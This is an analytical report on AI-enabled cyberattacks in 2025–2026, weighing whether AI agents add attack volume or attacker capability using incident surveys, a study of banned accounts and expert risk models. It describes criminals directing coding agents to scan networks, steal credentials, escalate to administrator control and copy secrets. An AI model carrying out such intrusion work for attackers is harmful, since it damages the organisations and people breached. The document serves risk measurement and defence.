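Uplift is also Anthropic's own judgement. The company considers whether AI helped attackers move faster, work on a larger scale or go deeper, and estimates what they would have needed without it. Its investigators know these attacks well, but they have no comparison group. Another investigator's estimate is much lower. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes extortionists who used a coding agent to scan networks and attempt attacks. Many commands failed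 at first, and the hackers kept refining their instructions until some worked. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, the company that found the conversations, thought the agent made them perhaps 30 to 50% faster. That gain is valuable to a criminal business, but it is far from replacing a team.

The two estimates can both be right, because the attackers used agents differently. Sela's hackers supervised an assistant on each victim's network, so their own time still limited them, while the hacker of the online shops had no such limit. Agents that try 1,200 sites replace labour, and they also replace skill if the attacker doesn't already know how to break into a website. The documented cases are good evidence that one person can now run a campaign that once took a team, but much weaker evidence that a person without skill can run a sophisticated one.

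This record may also lag behind what agents can do. The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the stronger Mythos and Fable models, which have additional safeguards. The spies who used Cairn relied on Chinese models that anyone can download. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, interviewed in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), points out that open models of similar ability can be cheaper for attackers, though harder to set up. If open models come to match the ones that broke into AISI's Zero Energy range 12 times out of 12, an attacker could give the same short instructions and get a much more capable attack.

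## Are there more attacks, and are the attackers more capable?

Counts give some idea of how common attacks with agents are, which individual campaigns can't show. The most dramatic counts so far come from the companies that victims call after a break-in.

### The surge of October 2026

Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to break-ins, sell security technology or provide insurance. Most had seen a steep increase in breaches in October 2026, and many put it at between 30 and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The individual figures vary widely:

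| Firm | Change in October 2026 | What the firm counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Threefold | Cyberattacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than double | Incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | Cases | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up by about two-thirds | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a comparable period |
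| LevelBlue | Up 60% | Cases | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% | Cases | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | No change | Incidents | October 2025 |

McCarthy and Ramati reported in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026) that requests for investigation at Wiz tripled, but they don't give the comparison period.

Some responders ran out of staff. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. One American company that called that day eventually agreed to pay a ransom. According to Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, the gang replied that it was too busy and would come back when it had capacity. This is a second-hand story about one gang, but a gang has little reason to keep a willing payer waiting. The story also fits the expectation that staff shortages limit what criminals earn from cheap break-ins.

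### What the counts measure

These figures measure responders' workload, which can rise even if attacks don't. If one firm turns a victim away, the victim will call another, so a single breach can produce several requests. If half of all firms are full, a victim who calls them at random makes two calls on average, and requests double without any extra victims. Wiz's threefold rise could then mean only 1.5 times as many victims. The effect is probably smaller at GuidePoint, because its regular customers would normally call it first.

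People also ask for help when they only suspect a breach. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. News like that makes other website owners want an investigation too. In *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, Jones (2026) attributes the extra work to both agents and such flaws.

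The number of victims turned away exaggerates an increase in demand, because a firm starts refusing work only when it is full. Suppose a firm can handle 100 cases a month and normally gets 95. If 130 victims call the next month, demand has risen by 37%, but refusals have gone from none to 30. The number of cases handled understates the increase, because it can't exceed the firm's capacity.

Responders also hear only about breaches that someone notices, and agents can be easy to notice. McCarthy and Ramati describe agents that guess passwords in bulk, probe every service they can reach and label their own work "pentest" or "recon". If 200 companies suffer a breach and half notice, responders get 100 cases. If three-quarters notice, responders get 150 cases, which is 50% more even though the number of breaches is the same.

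These effects probably do not explain the whole surge. Most of the firms compared October with the same month a year earlier, which rules out a seasonal pattern. If victims had merely moved from one responder to another, some firms should have reported a fall, but none of those that gave Reuters a figure did. Most of the firms sell protection and benefit from public alarm, but so do Sophos and Huntress, which reported no change.

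More attempts and a higher success rate both raise the number of breaches, so even a perfect count would not show whether attackers had become more active or more capable.

Counts of attackers don't help much either. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that the response firm S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 in 2024. But it also describes the ransomware business as fragmenting, and when a gang splits in two, the number of groups rises even if the number of criminals stays the same.

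### Did AI cause the increase?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI was contributing to the speed and scale of attacks but that its effect on their frequency was unknown. Recorded attacks had increased, but this could be because defenders had become better at detecting them. They judged that, from 2024 to 2025, AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing. Its contribution to the theft of data and passwords seemed limited and secondary to other causes, although some of the attackers would probably not have acted without it.

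Statistics from that period also differ on how much attacks increased. One source that Bengio and colleagues cite recorded 87% more ransomware and other destructive attacks, whereas TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) puts the rise in ransomware in 2025 at 8%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same attacks or period, but the gap is so large that it would have been hard to say how big an increase there was for AI to account for.

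The evidence that AI makes attacks more frequent is stronger for October. Wiz has seen attackers use ARTEX, a free program for running hacking agents, since late September 2026, and several of the largest increases followed within weeks. Better detection would probably have produced a more gradual rise. In the cases Wiz investigated, the agents also tended to label their work, which is direct evidence that attackers used them. ARTEX has hundreds of modified versions, and McCarthy and Ramati stress that many unrelated operators use it, so a single gang can't be responsible for all the activity.

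However, part of the surge was concentrated in one industry. At least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed incidents in October. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) connects these incidents to a series of agent attacks that gave criminals access to AI models at other people's expense. By 23 November, companies had disclosed another twenty related incidents. Wiz, which protects cloud systems, would see more of these attacks than most responders. Rapid7's increase began well before October, and its vice president Christiaan Beek calls it "a year-long climb in volume".

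No firm in the survey published the share of its October cases that involved agents. Even that share would overstate AI's effect, because some attackers who now use agents would otherwise have attacked by hand. If a responder's cases rise from 100 to 150 and 80 of the 150 involve agents, cases without agents have fallen to 70. If nothing else has changed, agents account for 50 additional cases, and in the other 30 they replaced older methods.

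AI has therefore very probably increased the number of successful break-ins since Bengio and colleagues wrote, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What does "linked to AI" mean?

Some widely quoted figures seem to show AI's share of attacks. In October 2026, a headline read *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (CBS News, 2026). The number comes from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that they all worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

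The *Ransomware Risk Report* (Semperis, 2026) states that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and that 44% of victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI agents or systems. These two figures add up to exactly 84%, which suggests that Semperis combined them. If so, the AI belonged to the victim in more than half of the cases behind the 84% figure, and the attackers in those cases may not have used any AI of their own.

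The headline also presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. The CBS article refers to attacks experienced by 84% of surveyed victims, and 69% of respondents had been targeted more than once in the past 12 months. If every victim suffered three attacks, each with an independent 45% chance of involving AI, about 83% of victims would have experienced at least one attack that involved AI, even though most attacks did not. This could have happened in the survey if respondents were thinking of all their attacks rather than just one.

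Victims also can't easily tell whether an attacker used AI. Even Bitdefender's investigators could only infer it in the attack on British schools. Proofpoint's *65% of Organizations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026) surveyed 953 professionals. Respondents assessed what AI had added to an attack, but they couldn't compare it with the same attack without AI.

An attack's link to AI can also be too weak to mean much. *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (Axios, 2025) reports a finding by the security company ReliaQuest that 80% of the gangs that rent out ransomware offered their customers automation or AI tools, but responders said that most cases of criminals using AI were still outliers. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (ITPro) reports that by September 2026, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was prepared to assume that every attacker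 used AI in some capacity. If he is right, every attack has a link to AI, including those that would have happened without it.

The same problem affects a figure from CrowdStrike, which recorded 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) describes this as a near doubling of AI-enabled attacks. If ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year, and two of them use AI in the first year and four in the second, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 200 to 400, but the total is still 1,000. CrowdStrike's figure may also reflect more attacks overall, but any such count will rise as AI use spreads.

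### New methods or greater efficiency?

CSIS objects to the 89% figure for a different reason, saying that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. In spring 2026, it argued that AI adds speed, volume and "noise" to what attackers were already doing. Some attackers begin scanning for a newly announced flaw within minutes, often before security teams have finished reading about it. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on traditional ones. By contrast, CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication when Russian spies built a language model into a malicious program called LameHug.

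CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". It considered GTG-1002's espionage campaign exceptional and the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more typical. In the Mexican breach, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers but directed every stage himself.

That part of the argument is out of date. By October 2026, agents with brief instructions were breaking into the websites of more than 100 companies. Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack by September, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, but an attack doesn't count as fully autonomous if a person chooses the goal. In one case Google observed, attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

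CSIS also claimed that AI wasn't producing zero-days "at scale". Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company had identified using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. Even with the possible zero-days that GTG-10007 found, there are only a few cases. But they bear on both capability and volume, because an attacker who finds one unknown flaw in popular software can use it against thousands of victims.

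The claim about methods has held up better. Investigators of the 2026 campaigns mostly found old flaws, weak passwords and stolen logins. Ransomware attacks also usually began in familiar ways, and 79% started from compromised identities, according to Sophos' *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026). But Sophos surveyed the 2,158 victims between January and March, before the strongest models of the year appeared. Its security chief, Ross McKerchar, expects better open-weight models to give attackers a growing advantage in finding and exploiting flaws.

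But attackers can become more capable without inventing anything, as CSIS accepts when it predicts that mid-level groups will catch up with the best. Its evidence suggests that by the spring of 2026 AI had not yet greatly increased what the best attackers could do, but it doesn't show how many less capable attackers had improved.

### Were the October attacks more serious?

Beek of Rapid7 told Reuters that lower-level intrusions were spiking while the number of severe incidents stayed level. For example, if 20 of 100 incidents were severe in October 2025, 20 of 141 would have been severe a year later, a drop from 20% to 14%. If agents were making many attackers more capable, severe incidents should have become more common too, so the flat number is the clearest sign in the survey that AI mainly adds attacks of ordinary quality.

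It is one firm's experience, however, and severity depends on the defence as well as the attacker. A skilled intrusion that staff stop within an hour may never count as severe. Some firms in the survey saw critical cases rise, and Sophos billed 23% more hours for the same number of incidents. Attackers may have got further in, but the victims may instead have been larger, or the agents may have left more traces to examine.

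A single campaign can also look crude in its attempts to break in but skilled once inside an organisation's systems. Between late October and mid-November, Wiz connected one operator, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The operator's agents mostly made clumsy attempts, such as trying stolen logins and testing public sign-up pages. At one organisation, however, they used stolen credentials to get into private code, moved from there into its cloud systems and copied the secrets they found. They also used a stolen access key to work their way up to full administrator control of a group of its machines.

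A responder would record many failed or minor intrusions and one deep one. Agents that try every route at many organisations will sometimes find one that leads deep into a network, so severe incidents can increase with the number of attacks even if the attackers are no more capable than before. In incident totals, the theft of about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the same month also counts the same as a break-in at a small online shop.

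### A study of 832 banned accounts

Attackers' requests to AI models are another source of evidence on capability. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts chosen had enough detail to classify the activity under the MITRE framework, which gave 13,873 observations.

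The researchers scored each actor from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the actor asked for, and the observed or potential impact. They added the components instead of multiplying them so that a missing one wouldn't reduce the score to zero. Someone who builds working malware can therefore score highly even if there is no known victim. The score measures how much concern a case deserves, not how difficult the operation was or how likely it was to succeed.

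The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests AI is helping attackers carry out increasingly sophisticated operations more easily. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators got better at finding serious cases or documenting them in detail, the sample would look more dangerous even if attackers hadn't changed. For the same reason, a selected sample can't show how quickly the total number of attackers is growing.

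The scoring could also have affected the result. It relies partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which can misjudge what a person is trying to do. Scores would rise if the classifiers began to flag more of the same behaviour as harmful. Sorting actors into categories also makes a gradual change look abrupt. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would raise the share above a fixed threshold from 33% to 56%.

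The attackers' ratings jumped, but their requests changed much less. The median actor used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Searching for accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing attack tools became 12% less common. These changes suggest a modest shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, which gives the researchers' interpretation some support.

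Most attackers still used AI mainly to prepare for attacks. Of the 832, 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which counts the AI's contribution to the attack and its potential impact, and both are greater when the AI works inside a victim's network. The 6.5% covers only the use of Claude up to March 2026. Several later campaigns used agents inside victims' networks, but there is no comparable count for them.

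If AI can replace skill, how dangerous an attacker is should depend less on how skilled he is. Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the score and found that its correlation with the remaining components was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the other components. The researchers conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled.

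If AI were making up for a lack of skill, we would expect a weak correlation, but it could have other causes. Experts may need less help from the model, which would lower their scores even if their attacks are more dangerous, because the model's contribution is one of the remaining components. The selection of accounts could also weaken the correlation. If Anthropic notices beginners only when they attempt something alarming, and misses many of the most careful experts, the sample would contain unusually dangerous beginners and unusually careless experts. Skill would then seem to matter less than it does among attackers in general. There is also no figure from before AI to show whether the correlation was ever stronger.

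The study found no significant difference in risk between actors who used agents and those who used a chatbot. About 80% of the actors used Claude Code, but someone can use it just to write a program that he then runs himself, so the finding doesn't mean that autonomous execution adds nothing. GTG-1002, which had Claude carry out most of its attacks, received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of actors rated medium risk. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the software the group had built around the model, which let the agent connect one stage of an attack to the next.

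## How do expert estimates divide the added harm between volume and capability?

Incident counts can't separate the effect of more attacks from the effect of better ones. Another approach is to ask experts about each part of the harm formula. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, did this in the December 2025 study that the formula comes from. Its researchers estimated how much AI would change the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage per success, then calculated how much each factor added to the total harm.

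### How SaferAI made its estimates

SaferAI chose nine scenarios, each combining a level on RAND's scale with a type of target and a type of attack. It looked for attacks that were common or realistic and that AI was likely to help with. For each scenario, it first estimated the yearly harm without useful AI.

In one scenario, an OC3 gang gets into a small firm through a flaw in a public website or device, steals its data and locks its files. SaferAI started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers. It assumed that 200 of them were gangs of about ten people, that 40% of those gangs targeted firms of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those got in through a public website or device. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40. If each gang makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each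 success costs about $0.8 million, the yearly harm is about $102 million.

SaferAI then linked the factors to what AI models can do, using two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked, for example, how likely an attacker would be to gain higher privileges in a small firm's network with an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. The study compares attackers with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that can solve even the hardest tasks SaferAI selected.

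SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each question, discussed their answers in an online workshop and then revised them. The small-firm scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. That work took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's later summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, so the experts covered only that scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

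To combine the estimates, SaferAI ran a simulation that repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. This produced a range of possible yearly losses for each scenario.

### How to divide a product

Suppose AI doubles the number of actors, multiplies attempts per actor by 1.5, triples the chance of success and multiplies damage per success by 1.2. Harm then grows 10.8-fold, for example from $10 million to $108 million. There is no obvious way to say how much of the extra $98 million comes from the additional actors. Doubling their number adds $10 million if it happens first, but $54 million if it happens last, because the other factors have by then raised harm to $54 million.

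SaferAI solves this problem with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If every factor grows, the share of each is

**share = logarithm of the factor's growth ÷ logarithm of the growth in total harm**

| Factor | Growth | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 2 | 0.69 | 29% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.5 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Chance of success | 3 | 1.10 | 46% |
| Damage per success | 1.2 | 0.18 | 8% |
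| Total | 10.8 | 2.38 | 100% |

The order of the changes no longer matters. If a factor shrinks, its logarithm is negative, and SaferAI divides by the sum of the absolute values of the four logarithms.

In this example, the chance of success has the largest share of the four factors. But actors and attempts together triple the volume of attacks, so volume also accounts for 46%. Ranking the four factors separately can make volume look less important than it is, because the ranking splits volume in two. The shares also don't show how much harm grew, since a factor could account for most of a tiny increase.

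### What the estimates show

No single factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios. The same factor was often crucial in one and unimportant in another, and the pattern changed between the two levels of AI. The results for each scenario were as follows:

| Level | Attack | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect a firm's payments | Largest increase in harm with the AI of October 2025; volume grows strongly |
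| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Volume grows strongly; the AI of October 2025 doesn't improve the chance of success |
| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell | At least one factor falls |
| OC3 | Flooding a website with traffic | At least one factor falls |
| OC3 | Ransomware, small firm | More gangs and many more successful attacks |
| OC3 | Ransomware, large firm | Few additional gangs; harm falls with the AI of October 2025 |
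| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Successful attacks grow more than against the large company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity company | The number of attackers grows more than against the regional company |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons maker | All four factors fall with the AI of October 2025 |

Data theft with purchased passwords comes closest to a pure increase in volume, because the AI of October 2025 adds attacks without making each one more likely to succeed. In seven of the nine scenarios, however, that AI raises the chance of success. SaferAI found no clear relationship between an attacker's level and the size of this increase.

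For ransomware against small firms, SaferAI published the simulated experts' estimates in enough detail to compare volume with success. These are the most likely values:

| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
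| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the most capable AI, attack volume grows about 2.2-fold. None of the five steps in an attack improves dramatically, but their gains multiply, so an attack is about 2.1 times as likely to succeed. Leaving damage aside, volume accounts for slightly more than half of the combined growth and success for the rest. SaferAI's own division uses averages rather than most likely values, so its shares may differ.

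Attempts per actor were never the largest source of change in any scenario. The simulated experts cited the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure, and some of the human experts also thought that gangs might not want to attack much more often. Events in 2026 cast doubt on this. The hacker who attacked online shops that autumn tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks, while the table's estimate for a whole gang with a much better AI than existed in 2025 is 250 attempts a year. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because breaking into a shop's website takes less work than a full ransomware attack. But if ransomware gangs increased their attempts even to 1,200 a year, attempts per actor would grow sixfold and become the largest source of change.

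The human experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new gangs. Some argued that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business isn't technical, because established groups choose whom they work with, and one, LockBit, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can obtain. Some replied that a gang needs a reputation, because victims have to believe its threats.

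There was a similar dispute about skill. AI might help the weaker OC3 gangs most, which would raise the average chance of success. But one argument in the workshop was that a few strong gangs carry out most of the attacks, in which case improving the weaker gangs would change that average very little.

### Do attackers move to larger targets?

Success rates may not show that a gang has moved to larger, better defended organisations, so SaferAI also compared small and large targets of the same kind of attack.

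The study found no clear sign that AI shifted ransomware gangs toward larger firms. In the expert estimates, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small firms but added hardly any attacking large ones, and successful attacks on large firms rose only modestly. The results for electricity companies were mixed. The number of attackers targeting large companies rose more than the number targeting regional ones, especially with the most capable AI, but successful attacks on large companies rose less. More attackers may have been willing to try a hard target without becoming much better at hitting it.

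These comparisons can miss some moves to harder targets. SaferAI measures growth relative to a world without AI, so if nobody in that world attempted an attack, any increase is infinitely large. SaferAI gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. It also acknowledges that entirely new kinds of attack would require a different method. The study therefore can't show how much harm AI would add by making new kinds of attack possible, and it covers less skilled attackers moving to harder targets only where some attackers at their level were already active.

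### Why does harm from espionage appear to fall?

It would be surprising if AI made the world's best spies less dangerous. The simulated experts suggested this could happen because an unreliable AI might mislead its users and slow them down, but they also acknowledged that operators at this level could limit such problems. SaferAI thinks part of the fall comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

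For quantities such as the damage from an attack, SaferAI calculates the average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

The simulated experts often gave ranges that were much narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. This can make average harm appear to fall even when an expert thinks harm will probably rise. Suppose the estimate without AI has a most likely value of $10 million and a range of $1 million to $100 million, which gives an average of $23.5 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $11 million but gives a range of $5 million to $20 million, the average falls to $11.5 million.

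The same problem affected the large-firm ransomware scenario, so it may also be part of the reason the estimates show no shift to larger targets. It also explains some of the falls in individual factors elsewhere. Shares calculated from such factors are weak evidence of what AI does for attackers.

### Can simulated experts replace human ones?

SaferAI compared the estimates of simulated and human experts for the small-firm scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates for quantities, such as the number of gangs, by up to 70%. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

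This matters for the division between volume and capability because volume consists entirely of quantities, while the chance of success is a probability. If the simulated experts' estimate of 18 gangs were 70% too low, the right number would be 60. Volume's share of the growth in the small-firm scenario, again leaving damage aside, would then rise from slightly more than half to about 73%. Damage per success is also a quantity, so its share could be too low as well. The simulated experts may therefore understate volume in the eight scenarios without human estimates, though nobody knows whether the gap is the same in all of them.

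The human estimates aren't a reliable benchmark either. The nine experts were whoever accepted the invitation, and they disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

Both groups also had to base their estimates on benchmarks that were poorly suited to some factors. The largest increase in harm was in amateur phishing, but neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people. According to SaferAI's summary, the team had not yet checked its models against real incidents.

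### What happens when attackers and defenders react?

SaferAI assumes defences stay fixed as AI improves and the factors don't influence one another. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected that attacks could multiply once they become very profitable, and that companies losing a lot of money would improve their defences. SaferAI agreed that these assumptions were probably the biggest drawback. It could add links between factors, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

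Such links would affect the total and also the meaning of the shares, which show where growth appears in the formula but not what caused it. Suppose agents double the chance of success, and the higher profits then attract twice as many gangs. The logarithms would assign half of the growth to actors and half to success, although all of it began with greater capability. If defenders then brought the success rate back to its original level, the study would record only the growth in actors.

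The commenter proposed asking experts directly about total damage so that they could account for such reactions. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that separate estimates show where the risk comes from. A direct forecast can't show that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. That question covers more than cyberattacks, and the answer doesn't show whether the experts were thinking of many attackers or a few very capable ones.

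The study's "state of the art" is also out of date, because it means the AI of October 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trends that AISI had measured. The estimates for the most capable AI are probably a better guide to late 2026. They include larger gains in the chance of success in every scenario except espionage. For the large electricity company, the simulated experts reasoned that the AI of October 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but an AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could.

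### A rival model built around one capability

Most assessments from 2026 don't divide the risk between volume and capability. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that AI increases the speed, scale and complexity of attacks, but its main findings don't indicate how much each matters.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, take a different approach from SaferAI's and model a single threat, worms that spread between computers by themselves and destroy or lock data. They divide the risk into how many actors are capable of launching such an attack, how willing those actors are and how much damage would follow. They consider the main technical obstacle to be the "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software remotely, with high privileges and without the user doing anything. Exploits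 of this kind developed by America's National Security Agency leaked in April 2017, and two major worms used them within about two months.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, assuming that anyone could download the model and it had no safeguards. The median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled to 15%. Expected yearly damage from all such worms rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

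The increases are probably more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures implausible because they are about ten times what would be expected from past worms, which is also a reason to be wary of asking experts directly for total damage. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round and ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview. The median respondents expected AI to reach the required level around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already reach it if released for download without safeguards.

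Halstead and Righetti's model gives capability a much larger role than SaferAI's does, partly because the two classify the same change differently. If thousands of moderately skilled hackers learn to write elite exploits, Halstead and Righetti count this as an increase in capability, whereas SaferAI's formula would count it as an increase in the number of actors. Respondents also attributed the higher risk to how many moderately skilled hackers there are and to their tendency to show less restraint than the leading states. In this case, AI would increase harm by giving a large group an ability that only a small group had before.

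The respondents agreed more about the size of the risk than about who would cause it. They differed widely on how capable middling attackers are and how willing states would be to release such a worm. Their disagreement about the source was greatest in the scenario where AI helps attackers.

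## Does catastrophic harm depend more on the number of attacks or on the capability of attackers?

Records of past losses, like expert surveys, offer evidence about catastrophic harm. They contain few catastrophes, but they show how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and that rate affects how much danger extra attacks or more capable attackers would add.

### How heavy is the tail of cyber losses?

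Cyber losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a handful of events can account for much of the total. One breach exposes a few hundred records, while another exposes a hundred million.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents since 2000, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost control of personal data. Above about 70,000 records, incidents of at least ten times a given size were only about five times as rare as incidents of at least that size. The chance of losing at least V records fell in proportion to V^(−0.7), which is a power law with an exponent of 0.7. With an exponent of 2, they would be a hundred times as rare.

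When the exponent is below 1, the theoretical average loss is infinite. Actual losses are limited by the number of records that exist, but their average tends to keep rising as more incidents are recorded, because eventually one is far larger than any before it. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds the same kind of tail in financial losses from 2008 to 2020, largely regardless of business sector. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. Such losses may be uninsurable, because an insurer can hardly set a premium for a risk whose average it can't estimate.

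Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found a different shape in *Hype and heavy tails*. Of the more than 20 distributions they tested on 2,253 American breaches made public over about ten years, only the log-normal fitted. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Like a power law, it has a heavy tail, but its average is finite and the very largest losses are rarer than under a power law.

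The two results conflict less than they seem. Maillart and Sornette fitted their power law only to large incidents, while Edwards and colleagues fitted breaches of all sizes, and the largest breaches in their data deviated from the log-normal curve. The choice of curve still matters for catastrophes, because the two predictions diverge further for losses larger than any on record. Both datasets count stolen or exposed records and have no information about deaths or power cuts.

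### Ten times the attacks or a heavier tail?

A simple example shows how extra attacks and more damaging attacks affect the largest losses. Suppose there are a million successful attacks a year, each costing at least $10,000, and that

**chance that a loss exceeds L times the minimum = L^(−a)**

The smaller the exponent a, the heavier the tail. The table starts with an exponent of 1.5 and then shows two scenarios. In the first, the number of attacks grows tenfold. In the second, the number stays the same but attackers can do more damage, so the exponent falls to 1.2.

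| | Starting point | Ten times the attacks | Exponent of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses above $1 million | 1,000 a year | 10,000 a year | About 4,000 a year |
| Losses above $100 million | 1 a year | 10 a year | 16 a year |
| Losses above $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 16 years |
| Expected total harm per year | $30 billion | $300 billion | $60 billion |

Ten times as many attacks make losses of every size ten times as frequent. Lowering the exponent by 0.3 multiplies the frequency of losses above L times the minimum by L^0.3, so the increase is greater for larger losses. Losses above 10,000 times the minimum become 16 times as frequent, and losses above a million times the minimum become 63 times as frequent. Lowering the exponent has a larger effect than the tenfold increase in attacks for losses above about 2,200 times the minimum, or $22 million.

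Total harm, by contrast, grows tenfold with the number of attacks but only doubles with the heavier tail. The number of attacks can therefore matter more for total harm, and capability more for catastrophic harm, even when both affect the same set of attacks.

The result depends on how far the exponent falls, and nobody has measured how agents affect it. If it fell by only 0.1, losses above a million times the minimum would become four times as frequent. Ten times as many attacks would make them ten times as frequent, so the increase in attacks would be the greater danger even at that size.

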